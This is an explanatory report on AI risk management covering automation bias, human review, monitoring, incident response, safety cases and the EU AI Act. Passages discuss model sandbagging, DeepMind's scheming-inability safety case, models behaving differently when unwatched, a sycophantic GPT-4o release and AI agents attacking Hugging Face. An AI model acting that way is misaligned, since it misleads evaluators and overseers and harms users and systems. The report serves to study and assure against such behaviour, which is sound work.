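Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. People may follow bad advice, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced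 readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers.

The opposite problem is that people ignore alarms that are mostly false. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed radiologists about software that detects bleeding in the brain. Only 12 of 65 agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and only two trusted the software when it contradicted their first impression.

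Conventional alerts have the same problem. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors override a median of 87% of warnings about drug interactions. Many of those overrides may be right. One medical centre's system produced 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts.

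The same radiologist can develop both habits. At the second hospital, 17 of every 20 flags are false alarms, so she has reason to take flags less seriously. Only about one in 940 unflagged images shows an emergency, so she also has reason to relax when there is no flag.

### Experiments on oversight

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the checks participants could run. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a manager would learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

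Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the gap doesn't prove that taking longer to review would catch more defects.

Errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The workers caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A bonus for accuracy didn't help, though it was just £0.75 and only the top 10% could win it.

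Some workers also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. These workers let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. In a hospital, where a missed error usually matters more than a needless query, it would be unwise to make rejection much more work than approval.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an AI. The work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers had labelled each answer right or wrong, so teachers only had to count. When the mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were still about 1.4 points off if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.6 if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the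 teachers, the error was 22% larger with the AI label. When the mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference. Teachers also left much of a colleague's mistake uncorrected, so most of the remaining error had nothing to do with AI.

Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to experts at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing their own jobs found a much weaker effect or none. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists giving a second opinion on mammograms corrected a wrong first opinion more often when it came from an AI than from a colleague.

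Experts can miss many errors even in familiar work. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. This was a simulation, so doctors may take more care with real patients, or less when they are busy.

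### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs enough time. Someone who approves 200 of an agent's actions in an hour has an average of 18 seconds for each. A buyer can't judge from a system's accuracy how much reviewing it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

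The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the AI. A doctor who sees only a draft letter can't tell that it leaves out an allergy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's answer if they had to decide before seeing it. Explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, but they help when they make its answer easy to check. The X-ray tool could hide its score until the radiologist has recorded her finding, although an image's place at the front of the queue would still reveal that the tool had flagged it. Placing some unflagged images at the front as well would make the position less informative.

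Even a careful reviewer may lack the information to spot discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make decisions with AI advice, and the professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. Unequal error rates don't show in a single application, so someone has to measure the rate for each group and compare them.

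Reviewers also need the authority to reject an AI system's output. A radiologist who may overrule the tool in theory, but must explain each delay to a manager, will probably overrule it less often than she should. The same applies to an employee who can reject an agent's work but would then miss a deadline.

Finally, errors have to occur often enough to keep reviewers attentive. In the programming experiment, people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the visible failure made no difference when the researchers compared all later tasks with all earlier ones. Detection also rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results, though practice may explain part of that. An employer can create these conditions by adding test cases with known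 errors and telling reviewers how they did. Airport security services do this with fake weapons in images of luggage.

Warnings and training can support these measures. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning made people less likely to absorb an AI's bias, although the participants were not medical experts and the medical task was simulated. Training has limits. In one trial, doctors trained in AI still diagnosed less accurately when the AI's advice was wrong. In a risk estimate, approval from reviewers who lack time, information or authority should count for little more than a printed warning.

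### Layers that fail together

Organisations often combine an automated check with a human one and multiply the two miss rates to estimate how many hazards both will miss. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that a person who misses 20% of hazards and an AI that misses 40% will together miss 8%. The 8% figure is correct only if the hazards the AI misses are no harder than average for the person.

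Suppose the X-ray tool and a radiologist each miss 10% of emergencies. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same 1% of emergencies, or one patient a month at the second hospital. Now suppose one emergency in ten is faint, and each of them misses 55% of the faint ones and 5% of the others. Each still misses 10% overall. But even if their misses are independent within each group, they both miss the same 3.3% or so of emergencies (0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05²), which is more than three patients a month.

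Automation bias makes this worse. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, AI support raised readers' scores from 69% to 90%, on a scale where 50% is guessing. Yet when the AI missed something, readers went along with it in 70% of cases. If the radiologist did the same, she would catch 30% of the tool's misses, compared with 90% if she judged independently, and 7% of emergencies would get past both her and the tool.

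Two human readers can share weaknesses too. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, AI software flagged 24 brain bleeds that one radiologist had missed, and a second radiologist also missed eight of them. Radiologists normally miss far fewer than a third of brain bleeds, so these were probably hard cases for anyone. The two radiologists may have missed more of the same bleeds, because the study could not count those that all the software missed as well.

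Before counting a second layer as extra protection, a risk manager can ask what could make both layers fail. If one copy of a language model checks the work of another, both have learned from the same data and may accept the same false statement. The four-hour waiting limit uses only a clock, so an unusual image can't make it fail, but it depends on staffing, as do the radiologists' own checks.

### Monitoring and updates

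The deployer should decide in advance how much a system must change after release to require action, because a month of bad results is easy to explain away once it has happened.

The second hospital expects 10 misses among 100 emergencies each month, but the number will vary by chance. If staff investigate whenever they count 18 or more misses, they will investigate in about one month in 100 even when the miss rate hasn't changed. If the miss rate doubles to 20%, the count will reach 18 in about 73% of months, so staff will very likely notice within two months. If it rises only to 15%, the count will reach 18 in about one month in four. The daily count of flags can reveal trouble earlier because staff don't have to wait for a confirmed diagnosis.

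The hospital also needs a rule for when to stop using the tool. Under the harm rates assumed earlier, the tool does more harm than the old queue once it misses a third of emergencies. The hospital might therefore return to reading images in order of arrival after 25 misses in a month, without waiting for the provider to find the cause. Someone on every shift needs permission to make this switch, and staff should practise working without the tool.

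A supplier's update can suddenly change how a system behaves, as happened when OpenAI released an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o. The hospital's contract can require advance notice of updates and give the hospital the right to restore the previous version. Before switching, the hospital can run both versions on stored images with known diagnoses. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 1,000 emergencies and the new one misses 80. The new version may have corrected 50 of the old misses and introduced 30 new ones. If most of the new misses are in women, the update may have made the tool worse for them even though total misses fell.

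If a language model runs on the supplier's computers, the deployer may be unable to keep the old version. The deployer then needs test cases to run after each change, and another way to do the work if the new version fails. In medicine, regulators can approve a plan for some changes in advance, but a hospital still has to check how each change affects its own patients.

### When something goes wrong

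The draft standard from iTeh Standards defines a serious incident as one that leads "directly or indirectly" to any of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

"Indirectly" includes delays that the X-ray tool can cause. The draft also covers the provider's duty to collect and review experience from use, so that the provider knows when it must correct something immediately. For this tool, the hospital has to supply most of that experience from its own records.

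After an incident, the hospital should save the image, the score, the software version and the order of the queue at the time, because an update may make it impossible to reproduce what happened. The tool's low score explains why the patient lost her place, but investigators also need to find out why nobody noticed for five hours. The hospital should investigate near misses in the same way, since they reveal weak controls before anyone is hurt.

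A poor response to an accident can cause further harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, then began to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. Its software had not detected that she was underneath, and it dragged her 20 feet before stopping with a wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move. Human approval suits this situation because such crashes are rare and a stationary car gives a person time to look.

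According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Cruise's remote contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but the company's crisis team had to find out on its own early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer that the dragging had happened. It took its cars off the road in the following weeks, amid allegations that it had withheld crucial information from regulators. Many of its leaders lost their jobs, and it cut 24% of its workforce.

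Cruise lost the trust it needed to operate because of how it responded to the crash, which injured one woman. Slow disclosure can also endanger other people when the rest of a fleet runs the same software. The hospital can decide in advance who has to tell whom. A nurse who learns that a patient waited five hours should be able to reach someone who can switch the tool off that night. The first report to the provider and the regulator should include the worst facts known, even if nobody yet understands the cause.

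## How is a system argued to be safe enough?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. A hospital that has read a provider's hazard list, risk estimates and test results still has to decide whether they show that the tool is safe enough. The safety case sets out the reasoning from those documents to that conclusion, so someone who disagrees can point to the step they reject.

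### Origins in British regulation

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. The offshore oil and gas industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988. High-rise housing is the most recent sector to adopt them, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

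*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that safety cases were part of a move from prescriptive rules to goals. Instead of specifying the thickness of every pipe in a plant, the regulator sets a safety goal, and the operator, who knows the plant better, has to argue that the plant meets it. This suits technology that changes faster than rules can. But the regulator has to be able to judge an argument, which is harder than checking a measurement.

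### Claims, context, argument and evidence

A safety case states a claim, the context in which it holds, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports it. The argument is easy to leave out. For example, a test in which a tool flagged 900 of 1,000 emergencies from medical images doesn't by itself show that the tool makes patients at a particular hospital safer. The safety case also has to explain why the test images resemble that hospital's images and why flagging emergencies reduces harm there.

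Goal structuring notation (GSN) draws a safety case as a tree. The main claim, called a goal, goes in a rectangle at the top. A parallelogram below it contains the strategy, the reasoning that splits the goal into smaller ones. The splitting continues until each goal is narrow enough for a specific piece of evidence to support it, and that evidence goes in a circle. Context, assumptions and justifications are attached at the side. A diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Many papers on AI use a simpler notation called Claims Arguments Evidence.

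### A safety case for the X-ray tool

Suppose the second hospital wants to claim that emergency patients are less likely to suffer serious harm while waiting than they were in the old queue, and that the risk has not risen for any identifiable group. The context is the current version of the tool, adult images from fixed machines, and a radiologist who reads every image. The strategy is to consider each way the tool could leave patients worse off.

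| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool flags at least 85% of emergencies | A test in which it flagged 900 of 1,000 |
| It misses no more than a third of the emergencies in any group | Miss rates from the same test by sex, age and ethnic group |
| No image waits more than four hours | Tests of the waiting limit, and six months of staffing records |
| Staff will notice and act if the tool gets worse | Monthly counts of misses, a written rule for stopping, and a practice switch-off |

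The one-third limit comes from the earlier estimate that a group with a higher miss rate would do worse than it did in the old queue. The strategy also assumes that the four sub-claims cover everything important, and the hazard analysis has to support that assumption.

The second sub-claim is the weakest. A defeater is a stated reason why a step in the argument could be false. A reviewer might write, "Most of the collapsed lungs in the test were in patients who already had a chest drain, so the tool may be detecting drains." Patients without a drain are also a patient group, and the evidence doesn't cover them.

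To answer the defeater, the provider collects 200 images of untreated collapsed lungs. The tool misses 60 of them, or 30%. That is below the limit of a third, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 37%, so the sub-claim might still be false. If the tool missed the same share of 1,000 such images, the upper end would fall to about 33%, just inside the limit, but collecting that many could take years.

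The hospital could instead narrow the claim to exclude untreated collapsed lungs. The safety case would then be accurate, but those patients would still wait behind the flagged images. Changing the system would help them more. For example, the doctor who requests the X-ray could mark a suspected collapsed lung, which would send the image to the front of the queue whatever its score. If doctors mark a quarter of the patients the tool would miss, the pessimistic miss rate falls from 37% to 28%. The safety case then needs a fifth sub-claim, that doctors do mark these patients. One defeater for that sub-claim is that doctors may stop marking patients once they trust the tool.

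### AMLAS, a method for the learned component

The fragment above contains little about how the provider built and tested the model. The University of York's AMLAS method covers this. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with an argument template in GSN, which the developers complete with their own evidence.

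In the first stage, developers take the safety requirements for the whole system, which come from hazard analysis, and decide which ones the model must meet. They also record the conditions in which the model will be used, such as the types of X-ray machine and how closely a clinician checks the output. Independent checks can reduce what the model has to achieve, but developers should allow for automation bias before relying on a human check.

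The second stage turns those requirements into numbers. "Put emergencies first" might become a minimum share of emergencies flagged, which must still hold when an image is rotated by up to 15 degrees. This can lose some of a requirement's meaning. In a driving example, the requirement to identify pedestrians in their correct position becomes a rule that the box drawn around a person may be at most 10% too large. Experts therefore have to check whether a model that meets the numbers would be safe.

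In the third stage, developers specify the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for predicting kidney failure that was trained on data that was 93.6% from men, an imbalance that a requirement for balance could have prevented. Accuracy depends on who labels the data and how. One eye-disease model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists resolved their disagreements over labels instead of taking a majority vote. Completeness is rarely achievable. For example, 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations, so developers have to identify which are missing from the data and argue that they don't matter.

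In the fourth stage, the developers build the model and log their choices. They test candidate models on data they did not use for training. If none meets the requirements, they go back to the data or the requirements.

In the fifth stage, people who are sufficiently independent of the developers verify the model using data chosen to make it fail. The developers must not see this data, because they could then train the model to handle those particular images without fixing the underlying weakness. Verifiers can sometimes use mathematical proof as well, but a proof that tiny changes to the pixels don't alter the model's answer is little evidence of how well it works in rain.

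In the last stage, developers test the model inside the full system, monitor whether their assumptions still hold, and plan for wrong outputs. In one of the guidance's examples, a pedestrian detector should be right on 80% of video frames, and the car uses the majority result from several frames. With five frames and independent errors, this would raise the accuracy to 94%, but the errors may not be independent, because a pedestrian in dark clothing may be hard to see in all five.

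AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly models that developers train once on labelled examples. It also assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct. Hawkins and colleagues had not yet validated the method on case studies when they published it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) later applied it to a pedestrian detection component for emergency braking, and counted 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. This example shows that a team can carry out the method, but not that the resulting system has fewer accidents.

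The York researchers have since added methods for whole systems (SACE) and for ethics (PRAISE), and Habli and colleagues combine both with AMLAS in what they call the BIG argument. For the X-ray tool, AMLAS would cover the model, and SACE would cover the queue, the staffing and the monitoring. PRAISE would address whether it is fair for ten missed patients a month to bear extra risk so that 90 others can benefit. BIG also has a separate part for general-purpose models, covering their dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. This part is less developed, and Habli and colleagues describe the available templates as preliminary. They want any such argument to contribute to a safety case for each system that uses the model.

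### Templates for advanced models

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that hold only under stated constraints from claims based on a system's capabilities. The X-ray tool's claim depends on constraints, such as the use of fixed machines. A general-purpose model has few constraints of this kind, so researchers have concentrated on what it can do. They have proposed four main arguments:

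| Argument | What the developer claims | What it needs as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm even without safeguards | Tests that try hard to bring out everything the model can do |
| Control | The model could not cause the harm with the safeguards in place | Determined attempts by testers to get past the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but consistently won't | Signs that it behaves equally well when it believes nobody is watching |
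| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | Proof that the advisers are competent and honest |

None of these is fully satisfactory. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates sixteen more specific arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would apply to very powerful systems. None of the sixteen gets the top rating on all three criteria.

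The simplest argument is that the model is unable to cause the harm in question. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) developed this argument in detail for cyber attacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer first describes plausible attacks, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person without expertise uses the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure with the skill of a trainee security professional.

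Nobody can safely test that on a real power grid, so the developer substitutes something testable. Evaluators give the model puzzles in which it has to find a hidden piece of text in a practice system. If the model scores below the trainee's level, the developer concludes that it can't raise a beginner to that level. The conclusion needs several kinds of evidence:

- Experts or experiments must show that puzzle scores predict success in real attacks.
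- Real beginners and trainees must attempt the same puzzles, to show what a given score means.
- Evaluators must give the model tools and extra training, as an attacker might.
- Evaluators must rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

Goemans and colleagues add defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, to the template. For example, a developer under commercial pressure may choose puzzles that its model does badly on, a problem that outside review helps with. A hostile government may also have better training data than the evaluators. A stricter pass mark helps here because it leaves a margin for attackers who get more out of the model than the evaluators did.

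Goemans and colleagues begin their template with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This is doubtful, since a model that is useless to a beginner might still save an expert weeks of work. They leave larger and more frequent attacks to further research.

New kinds of attack are a bigger gap, because nobody can test for an attack they haven't imagined. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to withdraw the model. Feakins and colleagues object that it uses this evidence to support a claim of no risk without arguing why it does. They are right that a step is missing, because the developer would probably notice an attack through monitoring, but perhaps only after the damage, and can't withdraw copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

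An inability argument also no longer holds once a model gains the ability in question. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it would be hard to claim that such models can't help with hacking. Their developer would have to argue from control or trustworthiness instead, and both are harder to prove. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument but does not claim that it would be sufficient, even for weaker models.

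### Paperwork and thin evidence

In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the 2009 Nimrod Review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues accept that this can happen when an organisation adopts safety cases but doesn't make a habit of questioning its own safety.

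They also acknowledge that little robust evidence shows safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted them mostly because they seem sensible. Better evidence would be hard to get, because an industry that introduces safety cases after a disaster usually changes its equipment, training and inspections too, which makes it hard to tell which change caused any later fall in accidents.

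Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases are useful for advanced models. Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does that for each hazard, from the first design decision until the system is retired. But they agree that many proposals for advanced AI fall short. These proposals start with a finished model and conclude that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and testing only confirms some of them. This is a good account of what a safety case should be, but knowing the theory doesn't ensure a good safety case, since the people who wrote the Nimrod's worked in an industry that already knew it.

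Some risk professionals wonder why the AI field chose safety cases, which aren't among the about 30 methods listed in ISO 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques. They suspect that safety cases appealed because people can write one in ordinary prose without first learning to analyse hazards and consequences.

That may explain some of the popularity, but most of the listed techniques serve a different purpose from a safety case. Brainstorming finds hazards, and Monte Carlo simulation combines uncertain estimates. Their results can serve as evidence in a safety case, which brings all the evidence together to argue that a system is safe enough to use. The practitioners' concern is justified when a safety case replaces these techniques. Touzet and colleagues point out that the writer of a safety case looks for the minimum evidence needed to support a claim, whereas risk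 modelling involves tracing the many ways in which harm could happen. They recommend using risk models to inform safety cases.

### Trying to prove the system unsafe

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is and overlook the rest. A persuasive argument can also discourage readers from looking for failures it doesn't mention. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe instead.

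Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, took this approach to a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

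Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the safety case. To challenge the claim about stealth, they looked for cases of severe harm that hadn't required stealth. One example was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The crash undermines a premise of DeepMind's argument, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Because it was an accident, though, it doesn't show that a saboteur would escape notice.

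The reviewers also found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. They judged the support qualitatively because they considered the probabilities needed for a numerical score too subjective.

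DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. Listing a defeater is useful only if someone then answers it, narrows the claim or openly accepts the remaining risk.

The review may be harsher than the safety case deserved. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had written it as research. They also had little contact with the company and no access to any unpublished analysis. They praise DeepMind for publishing the argument, which made the review possible, and attribute its gaps to the state of the field.

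Some of the most serious gaps could be found without technical knowledge. The safety case did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether the "internal deployment" it covered meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the document early and asked for the missing information. Likewise, if the top claim in the X-ray tool's safety case doesn't specify which patients, which version and how much harm it covers, a hospital manager can send the case back before anyone spends time on the evidence.

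## What do the general AI standards and the EU AI Act require?

In late 2026, most of the general rules for managing AI risk are still voluntary. The NIST framework and ISO 31000 are guidance that an organisation can follow as closely as it likes. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard, and an organisation can pay an outside body to certify its compliance. The EU AI Act is law, and a provider that neglects its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. However, those duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. None of these documents gives a figure for acceptable risk.

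### Guidance from NIST and ISO

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing includes deciding who is accountable for AI risk, keeping a list of the organisation's AI systems and planning how to retire them. Mapping involves describing what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. Measuring involves testing the system and tracking the risks found. Managing includes deciding whether to go ahead with the system, dealing with the most serious risks first and making sure someone can switch it off. Governing supports the other three functions because a test result is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it.

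NIST divides the functions into 72 outcomes. One of them, under "measure", is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. The X-ray tool's provider could meet this with a table of miss rates for men and women. A vague paragraph about fairness might pass too, because NIST doesn't specify a test or a pass mark. It also lets each organisation set its own tolerance for risk. The framework is therefore more useful as a list of questions than as proof of safety, and a buyer whose supplier claims to follow NIST should ask to see the results for a few of the outcomes.

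In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The profile covers 12 risks, such as invented facts, and suggests more than 200 actions. The main framework's wording is likely to change, because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The guidance is voluntary, but under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company that substantially complies with the generative AI profile, or with a similar recognised framework, has a defence if its own internal review uncovers a violation.

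ISO 31000 applies to any organisation and any kind of risk. The organisation sets risk criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks, and monitors the results. This process resembles the product safety cycle, but it serves the organisation's own objectives, so the organisation may take more risk to pursue an opportunity. ISO does not intend the standard for certification.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024) is the European draft of ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 guide that applies ISO 31000 to AI. It keeps ISO 31000's process and adds typical sources of AI risk, such as poor training data, a high level of automation and a lack of transparency. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC put the draft out for comment, but they are writing a separate risk management standard for the AI Act. In 2024 their joint AI committee declined to develop two key standards for the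 Act with ISO/IEC, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. JRC found the international work unsuitable because it tends to protect organisations' objectives instead of individuals, and this is a likely reason for the committee's decision.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. The organisation has to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, and assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. It also has to audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what has gone wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

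The certificate applies to the management system and does not show that any product is safe. Suppose the X-ray tool's provider follows its procedure for measuring miss rates by group, finds that the tool misses far more emergencies in women than in men, records the result and assigns someone to collect more images. An auditor could be satisfied with this even though the tool still misses far more emergencies in women.

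The certificate is still of some use to a buyer, because a company that records complaints and reviews them every quarter is more likely to notice drift than one without that routine. The buyer should check whether an accredited body issued the certificate and which offices and products it covers, since a company can have just part of its business certified.

### Article 9 of the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or is a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its use is on a list in the Act, such as hiring or critical infrastructure. The X-ray tool would be high-risk as a medical device. It might also be covered by the list's entry for "emergency healthcare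 patient triage systems", although it sorts images rather than patients.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and update the analysis with data from actual use. It must also consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable people. For example, the X-ray tool is intended for adults, but a hospital's network might still send it a 15-year-old's image.

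The provider then has to remove or reduce risks by design "as far as technically feasible", add protective measures for those that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. These steps follow the hierarchy of control. Taken literally, the first requirement is stricter than the British ALARP rule, which takes cost into account, because Article 9 doesn't mention cost. But the article covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or technical information, and providers will probably argue that this word allows them to consider cost.

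The same limit excludes much of what an STPA would find. If managers give the night radiologist too much other work, the provider can't hire a second one. It can only warn the hospital or add the waiting times of unflagged images to its monthly report. Other articles require the deployer to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. They don't require the deployer to run a full risk management process of its own, so a hospital would have to choose to look for its staffing hazards.

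Article 9 is stricter about testing. The provider must first define measures and probability thresholds, then test the system against them before release. The claim that the tool flags at least 85% of emergencies, with 95% confidence, could serve as one of these thresholds. A provider that runs the test first and then chooses a threshold just below the result breaks the rule.

Finally, someone must judge the remaining risk from each hazard acceptable, and the overall remaining risk too. The Act doesn't define "acceptable".

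### The draft standard on AI risk management

The draft European standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228) sets out a process for Article 9 in 71 pages. CEN and CENELEC based it on product safety, and some of its definitions come from ISO 14971, the medical device standard. The draft is not for managing the risks that organisations themselves face, according to iTeh Standards' copy, dated May 2026. It therefore has a different purpose from ISO 31000, which it discusses only in an annex.

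Management first sets a policy for deciding what risk is acceptable. The provider uses the policy to set criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk, and should do so before evaluating any of them.

Next, the provider describes the system's intended purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the characteristics that could create risk. It then looks for hazards and the situations that expose people to them. Foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems. For example, a hospital might connect the X-ray tool to an AI scheduling assistant that sends a radiologist home whenever the tool flags few X-rays. Emergencies that the tool didn't flag could then wait longer, even if both products worked as their providers intended.

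After estimating and evaluating the risks, the provider tests the system according to a written plan. It may test in real conditions for a limited time, which can require the informed consent of the people involved. It applies controls in the order of the hierarchy, checks that they work, and evaluates the risk that remains.

The provider needs to evaluate the overall risk as well as the risk from each hazard. Suppose it accepts one serious injury in five years from any single hazard, and the tool has five hazards exactly at that limit. Each hazard is acceptable on its own, but together they cause one serious injury a year. If the provider had also set an overall limit of one serious injury in two years, it would have to reduce the risk further.

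The provider reviews the whole process before release. After release, it collects and reviews information from use and acts on it. It keeps a risk management file throughout, and a buyer or an inspector should ask for this file first.

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify how strict those criteria must be. Two providers could both follow the standard even if one accepted one serious injury a year and the other accepted ten. This flexibility makes sense because no single number would suit both an X-ray tool and software that marks exams. But it lets a company with a product to sell decide how much danger other people should bear. The main restraint is that the provider must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the draft defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. If most comparable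 tools miss 5% of emergencies, a provider whose tool misses 10% will find it harder to call the risk acceptable.

Under the draft, damage to property or the environment counts only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. If an AI agent wipes a company's sales records, the process might not cover that loss.

CEN and CENELEC opened the formal consultation, called an enquiry, in May 2026. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, took comments until 9 July, and DIN, the German one, took them until 11 November. No result appears to have come out by early December. The iTeh Standards catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. The draft relies on another unfinished standard, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, so some questions will remain open after the draft is published as a standard.

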